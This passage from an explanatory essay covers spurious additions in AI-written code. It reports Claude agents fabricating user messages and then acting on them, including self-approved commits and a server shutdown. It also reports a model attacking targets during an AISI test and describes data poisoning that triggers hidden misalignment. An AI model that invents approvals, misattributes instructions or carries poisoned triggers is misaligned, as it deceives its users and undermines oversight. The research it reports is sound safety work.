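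Other researchers explain the spread as a by-product of the training process. Schreiber and Goldstein found that it appeared late, after the models had mostly learned to write insecure code. In five of the seven training runs where it appeared, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of that skill. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their own account is.

### Why an invented author is not a sign of bad character

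The experiments link writing bad code without being asked to hostility toward people, but they don't show that a model that makes up Daniel Hartwell has something wrong with it too. They show that deliberate training on hidden flaws can change a model broadly, not that every model with a flaw in its output has changed. Schreiber and Goldstein's early-stopped models wrote insecure code without any detectable wider misalignment, so even that narrow habit can exist on its own.

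An invented author name would be evidence of bad character only if badly behaved models wrote such names more often than other models do. Nobody appears to have shown that they do, and ordinary training is enough to explain the names. Of the three characters, the careless programmer is much more likely to write a false author line than the saboteur, who gains nothing by crediting a stranger.

Marks and colleagues reason similarly about odd mistakes. When a model miscounts the letters in "strawberry", they think it is trying to portray a competent assistant but lacks the knowledge to answer correctly. They do treat unrequested insecure code in training examples as evidence of malice. But honest programmers often write security holes, and a false name in a comment is much weaker evidence of malice than a hidden security hole.

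A pattern across many files could change this assessment. If a model gave correct notices for most code but put false MIT notices specifically on functions it had copied from GPL projects, that would look much more like concealment than guessing does. A researcher could also test whether training on false headers affects a model's answers to unrelated questions, as training on insecure code does. The researcher would train one model on good code with invented authors and another on the same code paired with requests for a sample name, then ask both models unrelated questions.

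Goal-directed misconduct looks quite different. *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, in The Indian Express, describes reruns of the July test for an October 2026 report by AISI. In those reruns, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 agreed when asked that attacking the target would be harmful, but attacked when left to continue its task.

### Messages the user never sent

Some users of Claude Code have seen it invent a message from them and then act on it. Edward James Young reported this on the forum LessWrong, with one example from Claude Opus 4.6 and one from Opus 4.7. In both, the agent was running on its own in a loop to monitor the training of other models. Between checks, it wrote messages labelled as the user's and followed them. Some were instructions to change how it was monitoring.

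Someone replying to Young described a case from late March 2026. Claude had asked whether to commit a change and update the project's instruction file. A background job then finished, and Claude answered its own question with "Yes, please commit", adding a preference for a default setting. The user interrupted and said they hadn't typed that. Claude agreed that the user hadn't written the message and said it had not changed anything.

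*Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) collects similar reports. In one, Claude decided that Dwyer's typos were intentional, published the work anyway and insisted that Dwyer had told it to. In another, from Reddit, it told itself to shut down an expensive server and attributed the instruction to the user. In a more comical example from Dwyer's earlier post, *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, Claude offered to look up more flight prices, replied on Dwyer's behalf that the ones it already had were enough, and thanked itself.

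Dwyer first suspected that Claude Code was labelling the model's own text as the user's. This is plausible because Paixão and colleagues found that two other agents recorded some of their own text under the user's role. But readers told Dwyer of similar mix-ups in other interfaces, including ChatGPT's website, so a fault in Claude Code alone is less likely. A reply to Young gives another explanation. A language model can predict either side of a conversation, and hidden markers around each message keep it on the assistant's side. If it fails to follow those markers, it may continue as the user. Dwyer also notes that the mix-ups seem to occur when a conversation nears the maximum length the model can read.

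Another person replying to Young had a more serious worry, that a model could invent permission to skip a failing test and so cheat while appearing to follow instructions. None of the published examples shows this, and most of the invented messages are ones a user might well have typed next.

The evidence is very thin: a few cases that users noticed and posted, with no count of the sessions in which nothing happened, so no one can estimate a rate. According to Anthropic's release notes for Claude Code, notices about background tasks now state that no human input has occurred, to prevent the agent from acting on made-up approvals. This change is the best sign that the problem extends beyond the posted cases. It fits the March case, where the false reply came just after a background job finished, but it doesn't show how common the problem was or whether it has been fixed.

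Invented approvals, even if they are rare, deserve more attention than invented authors. The agent may act on an invented approval immediately, and anyone who reads the log later will see what looks like the user's consent.

### Additions that someone planted

Someone may also have deliberately caused an addition that looks accidental. An attacker can publish text that links an ordinary cue to a particular package, web address or coding mistake, hoping that developers will train a model on it. If a model learned the link, its output would look like the result of any other spurious association or bad guess. In October 2025, AISI described joint work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggesting that such attacks, known as data poisoning, may be easier than researchers had believed.

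Dubiński and colleagues show how a developer who tests a model only on the standard questions could miss the effects of bad training data. They trained GPT-4o on a mix of ordinary helpful conversations and the insecure code, which made up 20% of the examples. The model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When they told it to write its answers as Python text, a format that resembled the insecure examples, the rate rose to 22.3%.

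The experiments were small and artificial, and an attacker would rarely control as much as a fifth of the data in any stage of training. Later training also greatly reduced misalignment. After GPT-4o had trained on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour, it gave misaligned answers to only 0.41% of questions with the Python cue.

A reviewer can't tell from one line whether someone planted it, but can consider who would benefit if they had. An attacker would gain nothing by planting Daniel Hartwell's name. An unfamiliar package or a link to an unknown company's paid service could give someone money or access, so it deserves a closer look even when a harmless mistake is more likely.
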